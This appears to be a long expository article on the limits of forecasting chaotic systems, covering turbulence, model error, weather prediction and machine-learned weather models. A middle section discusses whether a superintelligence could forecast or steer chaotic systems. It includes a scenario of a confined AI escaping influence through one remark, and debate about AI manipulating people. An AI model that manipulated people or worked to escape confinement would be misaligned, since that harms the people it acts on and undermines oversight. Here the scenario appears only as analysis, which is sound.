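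They describe two bursts of almost equal strength and similar appearance. Such bursts occur about once every 90 Lyapunov times. For one, the ensemble gave a probability close to 50% that the enstrophy would exceed a high threshold 5.6 Lyapunov times later. For the other, the probability at 5.9 Lyapunov times was less than 3%, and the forecast was hardly better than climatology. No other method with the same uncertainty about the starting state could have forecast the second burst that far ahead.

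The difference came from the large-scale flow several Lyapunov times earlier. The most predictable bursts followed a quiet period, with enstrophy about 25% below average and strong jets at right angles to the driving force. Before the least predictable bursts, enstrophy was about 15% above average and the flow had no such preferred direction. The pattern that Yuan and Lozano-Durán used as their single input measures the strength of these jets.

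Vela-Martín and Avila note that earlier methods had predicted bursts in this flow only about a tenth as far ahead as the best cases allow. Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning*, have since come closer to that limit with a generative neural network trained on simulated flows. Across 211 extreme events, its forecasts beat climatology for one to more than four Lyapunov times, usually one to two. Removing structures smaller than about 0.3 of the domain's width from the starting state hardly changed how far ahead the network could forecast. Yang and colleagues scored the forecasts only on events that happened, so false alarms did not count against the network.

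### Estimating the floor from data

If the system's equations are known, a large enough ensemble gives the conditional distribution. Otherwise the forecaster has to estimate it from a record, which is difficult when Z contains many numbers. Three readings with 100 possible values each have a million possible combinations, and a short record contains most of them once or not at all.

Counting frequencies in such a record underestimates the lower bound on error. Suppose an event is as unpredictable as a coin toss and each combination of readings occurs exactly twice. For half of the combinations, both outcomes are the same, so the combination seems to determine the event. The estimated entropy is then 0.5 bits instead of 1, and the estimated minimum error 0.25 instead of 0.5. If each combination occurs only once, the event appears perfectly predictable. Yuan and Lozano-Durán estimated their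 minimum errors from cells of this kind, so part of the gap between their trees' error and the minimum error with three readings could be an artefact of limited data.

Other estimators use the distances between neighbouring data points instead of fixed cells. Catt considers these estimators most practical for a single series of at least 200 values with no more than three past readings in the information set. Adding variables cannot reduce the true mutual information, but it may make the estimate less reliable. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán trained neural networks to estimate the mutual information for inputs as large as a whole plane of velocities.

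Rare events make the problem worse. Velichko and Pham (2026), in *Noise-Induced Predictability Redistribution Across Forecast Horizons of Extreme Events in Chaotic Dynamics*, studied a chaotic system with only 45 extreme events in nearly 50,000 time units. Adding random noise seemed to make the events easier to forecast shortly in advance, raising a measure of correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.456 to 0.546. But the noise also caused more events, which gave the model more examples to learn from. When they equalised the number of examples, much of the improvement disappeared.

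### Would a superintelligent forecaster face the same limit?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, that chaos limits even a forecaster with unlimited intelligence and computing power. Unlike Laplace's imagined intelligence, which knows the exact state of the world, this forecaster is subject to the laws of physics and has to measure that state. Every instrument has finite precision, and quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement. Chaos amplifies the remaining uncertainty, so they conclude that chaotic systems offer "diminishing returns to intelligence".

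Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if this makes some human behaviour unpredictable, people would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. They say it is still an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

The decomposition implies the central claim, that unlimited intelligence can remove all the model error but can't lower the floor for a given information set. How far such a forecaster could surpass people depends on how much of people's error is model error. In Kolmogorov flow, which is chaotic, perfect forecasts of the most predictable bursts reached about ten times as far ahead as earlier methods had. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where the post also appeared as *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, similarly said that a superintelligence would not be omniscient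 but that there is still plenty of room above human ability.

Another reply was that a superintelligence might collect much more data. If measurement precision limits the forecast, more data helps only a little, because the forecast horizon grows at best with the logarithm of the precision. More data can help far more when the limit is a hidden variable. In the Lorenz system, for example, adding one reading of x to a record of z removes an error as large as the climatological variance.

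A forecaster can also predict statistics instead of a particular trajectory, as astronomers do for Mercury's orbit. Heninger and Johnson accept that this works for relatively simple chaotic systems, but not for systems whose statistics change unpredictably. Several commenters replied that the forecast is often unnecessary, since people prepare for whatever weather may come, and a superintelligence could likewise choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable.

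The most ambitious reply was that a superintelligence could steer a chaotic system, because small interventions have large effects. The doubling map shows that this requires repeated measurement and correction. Suppose the state is close to a chosen trajectory, and someone measures it to within 0.001 at every step and nudges it back. The remaining error of up to 0.001 doubles before the next measurement, so nudges of at most 0.003 keep the state within 0.002 of the trajectory forever. Without the nudges, a forecast from one such measurement fails after about ten steps.

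Steering therefore works far beyond the forecast horizon, but only with constant measurement and correction. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a confined AI sets off a long chain of events with a single remark that changes someone's tone of voice. Steering doesn't make such a story plausible, because a single remark allows no later correction. A commenter added that other agents can counteract the steering, especially if they respond faster or base their decisions on randomness.

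One commenter objected that people already manipulate each other easily without being superintelligent. Another replied that if manipulation needs constant correction because the mind is chaotic, a retreat in nature would be enough to escape it.

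## How to tell the error floor from model error

A better forecaster can reduce only the part of the error that is model error. A forecast's score doesn't show how large that part is, because the score is the sum of the floor and the model error. If a forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1, the floor for its information set could be anywhere from zero to 0.1. Someone who knows the system's equations can estimate the floor by computing the outcomes of different states that fit the same measurements. For real systems, forecasters mostly rely on indirect tests, all of which are easy to misread.

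### Twin experiments

In a twin experiment, one run of a model stands in for the real system. The experimenter takes simulated measurements of that run, with the noise and gaps that real instruments would have, and uses them to forecast the run with the same model. Both runs obey the same equations, so the forecast has no model error. If the experimenter also makes the best use of the measurements, for example by averaging a large ensemble of states that fit them, the remaining error is the floor for those measurements. Lorenz ran a twin experiment by accident in 1961, when he restarted his weather simulation from rounded numbers.

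The method needs no real data, so its result applies only to the model. A model of turbulent air that leaves out the small eddies also leaves out their fast error growth, so its twin runs diverge too slowly. In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith warn against applying results from inside a model to the real world. They argue that decisions are more robust when people base them on their best estimates of real quantities than on quantities that are optimal only within an imperfect simulation.

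The simulated measurements also have to match the real ones. Many experimenters copy the full state, add a tiny disturbance and watch the two runs separate. This gives the error floor for a forecaster who measures every variable almost perfectly, which can be far below the floor for a forecaster with only three instruments.

### Shrinking the initial error

If the horizon formula holds and the model is perfect, the forecast horizon keeps growing as the initial error shrinks. If the horizon stops growing even though the initial error is still shrinking, something other than the initial error is limiting the forecast.

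Aksoy (2024), in *A Monte Carlo approach to understanding the impacts of initial-condition uncertainty*, tried this with the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x). Aksoy started pairs of runs between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³ apart and counted the steps until they differed by more than 0.1. When both runs used the same r, the horizon kept growing as the initial difference shrank. At r = 3.7 the Lyapunov exponent is about 0.35, so the formula gives about 13 steps for an initial difference of 10⁻³ and about 91 for 10⁻¹⁵.

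When the runs had slightly different values of r, each reduction in the initial difference added less time to the forecast horizon, and below a certain difference the horizon abruptly stopped growing. A larger error in r gave a shorter maximum horizon, according to *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, NOAA's summary of research in which its laboratory took part.

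The plateau appears because the wrong parameter adds a small error at every step, which chaos then amplifies like an initial error. The doubling map shows this most simply. Suppose the model is x → 2x + ε mod 1, so it adds an error of ε at each step. A forecast that starts too high by δ then has an error after n steps of

2ⁿ(δ + ε) − ε

Once δ is much smaller than ε, reducing δ further makes almost no difference. The table gives the number of steps until the error reaches 0.1.

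| Initial error δ | Perfect model | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 16.6 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 26.6 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 36.5 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 46.5 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

In the logistic map, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the parameter r adds at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of new error to the forecast at each step. At r = 3.7, this limits the forecast horizon to roughly 35 steps, whereas with the correct r, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁵ would allow about 91.

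In turbulence, the forecast horizon stops growing even when the equations are perfect, because smaller errors grow faster, so a plateau doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Aksoy notes that researchers usually associate a bounded horizon with interactions between scales, whereas the logistic map has a single variable and no such interactions. One way to tell the two causes of a plateau apart is to improve the model, which raises a plateau caused by model error but not one caused by the flow itself. This test is hard to carry out outside simulations, because forecasters can't choose their initial error and have to wait for better instruments.

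### Comparing spread with error

A forecaster with real data can compare the spread of an ensemble with the error of its mean. If the N members are independent draws from the true conditional distribution, the average squared error of their mean should be (1 + 1/N) times the ensemble's variance at every lead time. If the error is much larger, the ensemble is overconfident.

Forecast error can exceed the ensemble spread because the model is wrong or because the forecaster has underestimated the measurement error. How the ratio of error to spread changes with lead time helps to distinguish the two. In the doubling map, if the ensemble correctly represents a typical initial error s and the model adds the same error ε = s at each step, the ratio starts at 1, rises to 1.12 after one step and 1.25 after two, and levels off at 1.41. If the model is perfect but the ensemble starts too narrow by a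 factor of 1.41, the ratio is 1.41 from the beginning.

In Aksoy's simulations, model error reduced the spread relative to the error. Each group of runs started from values scattered around a common wrong value. As the error in r increased, the runs went wrong in nearly the same way, so their errors differed less relative to their typical size. The initial error at which this relative spread fell to half its normal value correlated closely with the initial error at which the horizon stopped growing (squared correlation 0.89). However, the starting values were scattered by only a tenth of their common offset, so the groups were far too narrow even without model error, and a well-built ensemble would behave somewhat differently.

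An ensemble can pass this test even when its error is far above the floor. If the forecaster ignores the measurements and draws the members from the climatology, the spread matches the error at every lead time. Forecasters can also add random disturbances to a poor model until its spread matches its error. Agreement therefore shows that the stated uncertainty is about the right size on average, but a better forecast from the same information set may still exist.

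### Shadowing times

A shadowing test removes the effect of initial-condition error by letting the forecaster choose the starting state after the readings have been recorded. The forecaster looks for the model trajectory that stays within measurement error of the readings the longest, and notes how long it lasts. If the model were perfect, the system's own trajectory would be one of the model's trajectories and would stay within measurement error indefinitely. If every model trajectory fails early, inaccurate starting states cannot be the reason.

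For example, suppose the real system is the logistic map with r = 3.8 and the model has r = 3.7. After the first step, the model never goes above 0.925, while the system sometimes comes close to 0.95. If the instrument is never wrong by more than 0.01, a single reading of 0.94 after the first step rules out every starting state of the model.

In *Diffusion, Deviation and Divergence*, Smith (2018) considers it easy to show that a model represents the dynamics poorly if it cannot shadow the observations under any reasonable assumption about the noise. The test is less informative when a model passes. The doubling-map model with the added ε can shadow the true system forever, because a model run that starts ε below the true state stays exactly ε below it. But the model's forecasts from the true state still have a fixed maximum horizon. If ε is small compared with the measurement error, detecting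 the difference between the model and the true system takes a long record.

A shadow can also be hard to find, especially with many variables, and a poor search makes a good model look bad. When some variables are hidden, the forecaster can choose values for them that prolong the match, which makes a bad model seem more accurate than it is. Smith adds that even models whose shadowing times are far longer than the intended forecast will give probability forecasts of limited quality.

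### The shape of error against lead time

Someone with a series of readings but no equations can still examine how forecasts deteriorate with lead time. George Sugihara and Robert May proposed this in *Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error in time series* (1990). To forecast each point in the second half of a series, they found the most similar short histories in the first half and took a weighted average of what followed them. They then plotted the correlation between forecasts and actual readings against lead time.

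In a chaotic system, the correlation between predicted and observed values falls as the lead time increases, because similar histories diverge. If the series is a regular cycle plus measurement noise, the correlation is below 1 but stays level, because the noise is no larger in next month's reading than in tomorrow's. Sugihara and May found that the correlation fell for measles cases in New York City and for marine diatoms off San Diego, but stayed fairly level for chickenpox, which they interpreted as a seasonal cycle with noise.

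In some random processes, as in chaotic ones, the correlation between forecast and outcome falls as the forecast reaches further ahead, so a falling curve does not prove chaos. Suppose each value of a series is a fixed fraction φ of the previous value plus a new random shock. The best forecast k steps ahead is φᵏ times the present value, and its correlation with the outcome is φᵏ. With φ = 0.8, the correlation falls from 0.80 at one step to 0.33 at five, although the process is not chaotic. No method can beat a linear forecast on such a series, so comparing the method with a linear forecast helps distinguish this case from chaos.

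The curve also cannot separate the floor from the error of the forecasting method. If the first half of the series is short, the analogues are poor, and the correlation starts lower and falls sooner. Model error does grow differently from initial error in the first few steps. In the doubling-map example, a forecast that starts from the exact state has errors of ε, 3ε, 7ε and 15ε. These grow by factors of 3, 2.3 and 2.1, whereas an initial error doubles at each step. After a few steps the two are almost impossible to distinguish, and measurement noise can easily hide the early difference.

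### Which limit matters more?

Leonard Smith has argued for decades that model error is a more serious obstacle than chaos. In *Disentangling Uncertainty and Error* (2000) he writes that chaos sets no prior limit on predictability. A forecaster with a perfect model can calculate how uncertainty about the present state spreads, and how precise the measurements must be to achieve a desired forecast accuracy. The resulting ensembles of simulations are "accountable", meaning that their probabilities are inaccurate only because the number of simulations is finite. Without a perfect model, no accountable forecast exists, even if the forecaster knows the statistics of the measurement errors exactly.

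Smith's argument is compatible with an error floor. He is concerned with whether the stated probabilities can be trusted, while the floor limits how much anyone can know. A perfect ensemble gives the right probabilities at every stage, even after it has spread as widely as the climatology. In a turbulent fluid with a ceiling on forecast time, however, no achievable precision is enough to forecast beyond the ceiling.

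Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, apply the argument to very small errors in a model's equations. Smith is one of the four authors. They imagine that Laplace's all-knowing intelligence has two apprentices. The senior apprentice has the true equations but imprecise measurements, and the freshman has imprecise measurements and slightly wrong equations. Both forecast the number of fish in a pond, as a fraction of the maximum. The freshman uses the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), but the true law is

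x → (1 − ε)·4x(1 − x) + ε·(16/5)·x(1 − 2x² + x³)

with ε = 0.1. The two laws never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step.

Frigg and colleagues gave both apprentices the same ensemble of 1,024 starting states and sorted the results into 32 equal intervals. The apprentices' distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four steps. After eight they were almost completely separate, so the freshman gave high probabilities to events that did not happen and low ones to those that did. To check that the first ensemble was not an unlucky case, they repeated the calculation with 2,048 different starting ensembles. After eight steps, the freshman's probabilities agreed with the senior apprentice's for only about a quarter of the ensembles, and for almost half they were about as wrong as in the first example.

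Even the four-step forecasts were too inaccurate to bet on. In another simulation, the freshman opened a casino and set odds from these forecasts, with payouts inversely proportional to his probabilities. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and followed crude rules, such as always staking a tenth of their money on events he gave a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their starting money and two were broke. In repeated trials, a casino with £1 million usually failed within a few rounds. A real casino would keep a margin, which would protect it against small errors in its probabilities.

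Frigg and colleagues call this sensitivity to small errors in the equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They consider it worse than the butterfly effect, because a forecaster can deal with that by stating probabilities but has no comparable remedy for a wrong model. In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues likewise argue that varying an ensemble's starting states doesn't help with errors in the model's structure.

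Frigg and colleagues use the idea of structural stability to argue that the problem is widespread. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar system has the same pattern of trajectories, apart from a continuous distortion. Almost all smooth flows on two-dimensional surfaces have this property, but Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that in higher dimensions some systems are not close to any structurally stable system. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that the model is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof that distributions must separate in unstable systems as they did in the pond.

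Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but question how common this is. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, sets out their main objections. Chaos has a rate at which errors grow, but a lack of structural stability doesn't determine how large the differences between similar systems become or how soon. Two systems can have different patterns of trajectories and still give nearly the same numbers throughout the forecast period of interest. Whether a model counts as structurally stable also depends on which other models it is compared with, and the set of all smooth systems may be far too broad for this comparison.

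Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms and maintain that structural error limits the probability forecasts of an unstable model in principle. Lam finds that the two sides agree more than their language suggests, since both accept that structural error is sometimes a real problem. He thinks a difference in the pattern of trajectories can matter even if nobody can assign it a growth rate, for example if the model has a different kind of attractor. He adds that Smale's theorem doesn't rule out stability in particular classes of climate models, and that the time scale on which instability would affect a climate projection is still an open question.

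The doubling map supports part of each side's case. If 0 and 1 count as the same point, the map is structurally stable, and the model x → 2x + ε has the same trajectories shifted by ε. If the forecaster knows the starting state to within an interval of width w, then after n steps the true distribution and the model's are both 2ⁿw wide, and they are offset by (2ⁿ − 1)ε. For ε = 0.005, the two distributions no longer overlap after one step if w = 0.001, but at least half of each always overlaps the other if w = 0.01.

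A small model error can therefore ruin probability forecasts even in a structurally stable system, as Frigg and colleagues fear. Whether it does so here depends on the size of the model error relative to the uncertainty in the starting state, not on structural stability. In the doubling map, a forecaster who knows roughly how large the model error ε is can partly fix the problem by widening the starting ensemble to cover it. The probabilities will then be reliable, but the forecast horizon will be somewhat shorter. In a complex system, the forecaster may not know how large the model error is or whether a wider ensemble would cover it.

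### Is there a ceiling on forecasts of drag?

In June 2026, Guan, Hu and colleagues reported a limit on machine-learning forecasts that they attribute to the fluid flow itself (*Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling*). They simulated the flow past a circular cylinder at five Reynolds numbers from 2,000 to 4,000, and trained a small neural network to forecast the drag on the cylinder from the pressure at points on its surface. They measure time in units of how long the undisturbed flow takes to travel one cylinder diameter.

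They chose the pressure signals from 32 positions, starting with the most useful one and repeatedly adding the one that improved the forecast most. Three signals achieved about 90% of the score that they estimated for an unlimited number. The score is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the drag, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and the climatological mean scores 0. At a Reynolds number of 4,000 the network scored 0.887 one time unit ahead. As the lead time t increased, the scores at all five Reynolds numbers followed

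R² = exp(−t/τ)

where τ differs between flows.

To explain this curve, Guan and colleagues ran what amount to twin experiments. They added tiny disturbances to the velocity of the simulated flow, ran the disturbed and undisturbed flows side by side, and measured the energy of the difference between them. The energy grew exponentially at first and then linearly. When they started with a much larger disturbance to represent a network's error, the energy grew linearly from the start, at the same rate as in the earlier linear stage.

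Lorenz's picture, in which error moves from small eddies to large ones, explains the linear stage. The error reaches eddies of size ℓ after a time proportional to ℓ^(2/3). In Kolmogorov's theory, the energy of all eddies smaller than ℓ is also proportional to ℓ^(2/3), so the energy of the error grows linearly with time. If the drag error grows linearly too, R² = 1 − t/τ at short lead times, which is almost the same as exp(−t/τ). At a Reynolds number of 500, the wake is nearly periodic and the linear stage doesn't begin abruptly. There, R² fell slowly at first and then quickly, and the exponential law failed.

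The perturbation runs are good evidence of how errors spread through this flow, but they do not show that no model could have a smaller error than the network. At a Reynolds number of 4,000, the linear stage began after nearly five time units, and the difference between the twin runs was still tiny after one. At that point, a forecaster with the exact equations and an equally accurate starting state should have made almost no error in the drag, but the network had already lost 11% of the variance. Most of that loss must come from what the pressure signals leave unknown about the flow or from the network itself.

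Missing inputs alone can produce an error that starts near zero and grows, even in a system that is not chaotic, such as the weight on a spring when the forecaster measures only its position. Similarly, surface pressure largely determines the present drag, but future drag also depends on the wake, where Guan and colleagues placed no sensors. For each signal, their network also received only the strength in one frequency band, over a window of 1.28 time units, and the rate at which that strength was changing. Adding sensors one at a time can also miss pairs that are informative only in combination.

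Guan and colleagues write that the limit holds no matter how sophisticated the algorithm is, but they used only one type of network, with five hidden layers of 4 to 24 units. They checked that the training record was long enough, and found that the most useful sensors were in nearly the same places as those with the highest mutual information with the drag. This suggests that the network relied on the right signals, but it doesn't show how much of the information in those signals it used.

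The shape of the curve doesn't show that the error comes from chaos either. A random process in which each value is a fraction φ of the last plus noise has R² = φ²ᵏ after k steps, which is exactly exponential with no chaos. Linear growth of the squared error explains only the early part of the measured curve, because 1 − t/τ reaches zero at t = τ, where the exponential is still at 0.37. The two sets of results also depend differently on the Reynolds number. The energy of the velocity difference grew at the same rate in all five flows, but τ divided by the variance of the drag fell as the Reynolds number rose, so the squared drag error grew faster in the more turbulent flows.

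The score of 0.887 therefore sets an upper limit on the error floor for these three signals, and the floor could be much lower. Testing larger networks on the same inputs would show whether the network caused some of the error, and adding sensors in the wake would show how much error the missing inputs cause. Measuring the floor directly would require starting simulations from many different flows that produce the same three pressure records and comparing the drag that follows.

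## What weather forecasting shows about the limit

Weather centres have checked their forecasts against the real atmosphere every day for decades, which makes the atmosphere the best-measured chaotic system that people try to predict. In 1982 Lorenz found a way to use a weather centre's existing forecasts to estimate how much of the forecast error came from the model.

### Lorenz's two bounds

*Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) used daily forecasts of the weather one to ten days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The study covered 100 consecutive days from December 1980 to March 1981 and examined only the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars. Maps of this height show the large highs and lows that dominate the weather outside the tropics.

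For each day he had the analysis, which is the centre's best estimate of the actual state, and ten forecasts made one to ten days earlier. The differences between the forecasts and the analysis are the actual forecast errors. They give a lower bound on predictability, since forecasters have already achieved that accuracy.

The differences between forecasts for the same day give an upper bound on forecast accuracy. Monday's analysis and Sunday's forecast for Monday are two similar states, and the centre's model ran forward from both. By comparing the two runs on Tuesday, Wednesday and later days, Lorenz could see how fast the model amplified a difference of that size. The centre had in effect run a twin experiment, free of model error, without intending to. If the model amplifies errors as fast as the atmosphere does, the growing difference shows how well a perfect model would forecast if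 it started with an error as large as that of a one-day forecast.

Lorenz described the growth of the root-mean-square difference E with

dE/dt = aE − bE²

so that small errors grow exponentially and the growth stops at E = a/b. For the whole globe, small errors doubled in 2.4 days and levelled off at 110 metres. After he corrected the mean and variance of the forecasts and considered only the Northern Hemisphere, where it was winter, the doubling time was 1.85 days. There, the actual errors grew only about a third faster than differences of the same size between model runs.

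Lorenz estimated from these curves that a perfect model could make ten-day forecasts as good as the existing seven-day ones, and 13.5-day forecasts as good as the existing ten-day ones, even if one-day forecasts did not improve. Halving the one-day error would add about two more days, roughly the time an error takes to double. He cautioned that 100 days was a small sample, that the analyses contained errors, and that other curves would have fitted the data about as well.

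He also expected the upper bound to move. Researchers had estimated that errors doubled in five days using the models of the mid-1960s, and in three days using a more realistic model in 1969. If errors grew still faster in better models, the upper bound would fall while actual forecasts improved, and forecasts would reach the bound sooner than expected from his figures.

Forecasts have since improved by about as much as he thought possible. Meteorologists often measure a forecast's skill by its anomaly correlation, the correlation between predicted and actual departures from climatology, and usually call the forecast useful while this correlation is above 0.6. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that ECMWF's forecasts of the 500-millibar height were useful for up to about 10 days, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier.

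This does not cleanly confirm Lorenz's estimate, because he assumed that one-day forecasts would not improve. Better observations have since greatly reduced the initial error, and satellites have almost eliminated the difference in skill between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres. Smaller initial errors also raise the upper bound, so the gap between the bounds has narrowed less than the improvement in forecasts alone would suggest. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies the method to recent ECMWF forecasts and concludes that they are much better than those of 1982 but still have considerable errors in near-surface variables.

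### Practical and intrinsic limits

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two limits. The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict with realistic errors in the model and the initial state, so it depends on both model error and the error floor for today's measurements. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict if the model and initial conditions were nearly perfect, and no improvement can extend it. Lorenz's 1982 upper bound lies between the two because it assumes a perfect model but uses the one-day forecast error of the time as its initial error.

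To estimate the intrinsic limit, Zhang and colleagues ran 20-day forecasts with ECMWF's operational model, which had a 9 km grid, starting on three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made two ensembles of ten forecasts. The starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's actual uncertainty about the atmosphere in the first ensemble, and by a tenth as much in the second. They also ran one pair of forecasts with an American model on a 3 km grid, fine enough to simulate thunderstorms at least roughly.

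They found that reducing the initial error tenfold would extend forecasts of midlatitude weather by up to five days, to about 15 days in total. Forecasts of small-scale weather such as thunderstorms would improve much less. With Lorenz's doubling time of 1.85 days, the horizon formula gives about six extra days, so the newer models still show most of the gain it predicts for this first tenfold reduction.

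The main 15-day forecast failed to predict a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. Another forecast, whose starting state differed by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly above.

Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh objected that the experiments used unrealistic initial errors and ignored the effect of model error. Sun, Zhang and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) that an estimate of the intrinsic limit must exclude model error. They agreed that achieving the five days would require better models as well as better measurements. They also compared their ensembles with archived operational ones, which include extra disturbances to represent model error. The operational ensembles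 spread faster at first, but after two days the growth rates were nearly the same.

Part of the dispute was about how to interpret an equation that both sides use in some form:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its final size, and β is the rate at which error appears even if the starting state is exact. While the error is small, the solution is

ε(t) = (ε₀ + β/α)e^(αt) − β/α

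This has the same form as the error of the doubling map with a slightly wrong model, and reducing the initial error ε₀ far below β/α also barely improves the forecast. So one can't tell from a good fit whether β comes from model error or from small eddies. Sun and colleagues point out that β includes model error when one fits the equation to operational forecasts, as Žagar and Szunyogh did, but not when one fits it to runs of a single model.

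### Why thunderstorms matter

Sun and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which two of them added random noise to a simulated atmosphere. The noise faded for the first 36 hours in a dry model but grew rapidly in a moist one. When moist air rises, water condenses and releases heat, which makes the air rise further. A tiny difference in temperature or humidity can therefore determine where a thunderstorm forms.

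Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), summarise how the error spreads, following a scheme that Fuqing Zhang and others proposed in 2007. Within 6 to 12 hours, two forecasts that began almost identically have clouds in completely different places. Waves and outflow from storms carry the differences to larger scales, where the Earth's rotation turns them into differences between weather systems. These differences grow until even the largest weather patterns no longer match. Today's forecasts start with errors so large that this last stage begins immediately.

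Selz and Craig used ICON, a physics-based model from Germany, to find out when the earlier stages become important. They started all their forecasts from 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America, and measured the energy of the wind differences within an ensemble. On a 2.5 km grid, with initial errors a thousandth the size of today's, this energy grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. After two days it was doubling about once a day. Because the energy depends on the square of the wind difference, the wind error was doubling about every two days, close to Lorenz's figure for pressure heights.

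On coarser grids, they varied the initial error from today's level down to a thousandth of it and ran the forecasts for 45 days. They counted a forecast as useful until the energy of the differences reached a quarter of its final level. Each reduction down to about a tenth of today's error extended the forecast by as much as the horizon formula predicts. Smaller errors grew faster, so further reductions added less and less time, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

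The test used only one start date, and its grids were too coarse to simulate individual thunderstorms. The result still agrees fairly well with a 2022 study by Selz and others, which also put the change in behaviour at about a tenth of today's errors. Sun and colleagues warn that estimates could still change once global models have grids finer than about 1 km and fully simulate moist convection.

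Other studies give longer times, mostly because they use different error tolerances. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites twin experiments by Falko Judt and Tobias Selz in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the midlatitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. It also cites a study in which ensemble forecasts had skill for up to about 23 days. Selz and Craig use a stricter limit, which a forecast reaches well before its error stops growing.

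The two-week figure is therefore a rounded estimate for midlatitude weather at a particular tolerance for error. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from the five-day error-doubling time of an early model. San Diego State University's *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* summarises a 2024 paper arguing that the limit is a hypothesis rather than a universal ceiling. Palmer notes that two weeks may be about right on average, but that some weather situations are predictable for longer and others for less.

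### Machine-learned weather models

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network that takes the present state of the global atmosphere and predicts a later state, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. For longer forecasts, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting state. Most developers train these networks on about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

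ECMWF has used a model of this kind, AIFS Single, operationally since February 2025, and an ensemble version since July 2025. It reports that both are more accurate than its physics-based forecasts for most quantities, at the surface and higher up. This improvement does not extend useful forecasts past the two-week limit. The official version of Pangu-Weather, an earlier machine-learned model, gives useful forecasts of the 500-millibar height up to 9.3 days ahead when run in 24-hour steps.

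AI weather models misrepresent how tiny errors grow in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather amplified errors of today's size about as fast as physics-based models do, but amplified tiny errors no faster than larger ones. If the atmosphere behaved this way, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

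Selz and Craig (2026) tested six machine-learned models, including one that uses a neural network only for processes too small for its grid. None of them consistently reproduced the physics-based results. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no fast growth of tiny errors. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, did show fast growth, with an apparent limit of about 15 days. But this growth came from numerical noise and had little to do with where it was raining. Running GraphCast on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip reduced the noise and raised the apparent limit to about 17 days. In two other models, the fast growth disappeared on an ordinary processor.

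Selz and Craig think the training data are responsible. These reconstructions of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test. A network that minimises its average error on such data learns to predict the mean of the outcomes that could follow from a given analysis. This mean hardly changes when the analysis changes by a thousandth of its uncertainty.

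Such a network approximates the conditional mean m(Z), so its insensitivity to tiny changes does not harm a daily forecast. But that insensitivity makes the network a poor substitute for the atmosphere in a twin experiment. The intrinsic limit depends on how the atmosphere responds to a change in its actual state, and the network's runs show instead how the average forecast responds to a change in the analysis.

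Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead attribute the lack of fast error growth to coarse-graining, which means leaving small scales, fast changes or some variables out of the training data. They found the same lack of growth in networks trained on a simplified climate model's output, which contains no observational errors.

Researchers tested this idea on a version of Lorenz's 1996 model with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design and error measure on different parts of the data. Networks that received only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast those variables well and did not amplify tiny errors any faster than larger ones. Networks that received every variable at every time step amplified tiny errors faster than larger ones, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about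 seven times less accurate.

The network with more information makes worse forecasts. Extra information can't raise the error floor, so the additional error must be model error. A network that predicts the fast variables makes small mistakes in them at every step, and these soon spread to the slow variables. A network trained only on the slow variables avoids this source of error by learning the average effect of the fast ones. In the test, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in such a network than in the true system.

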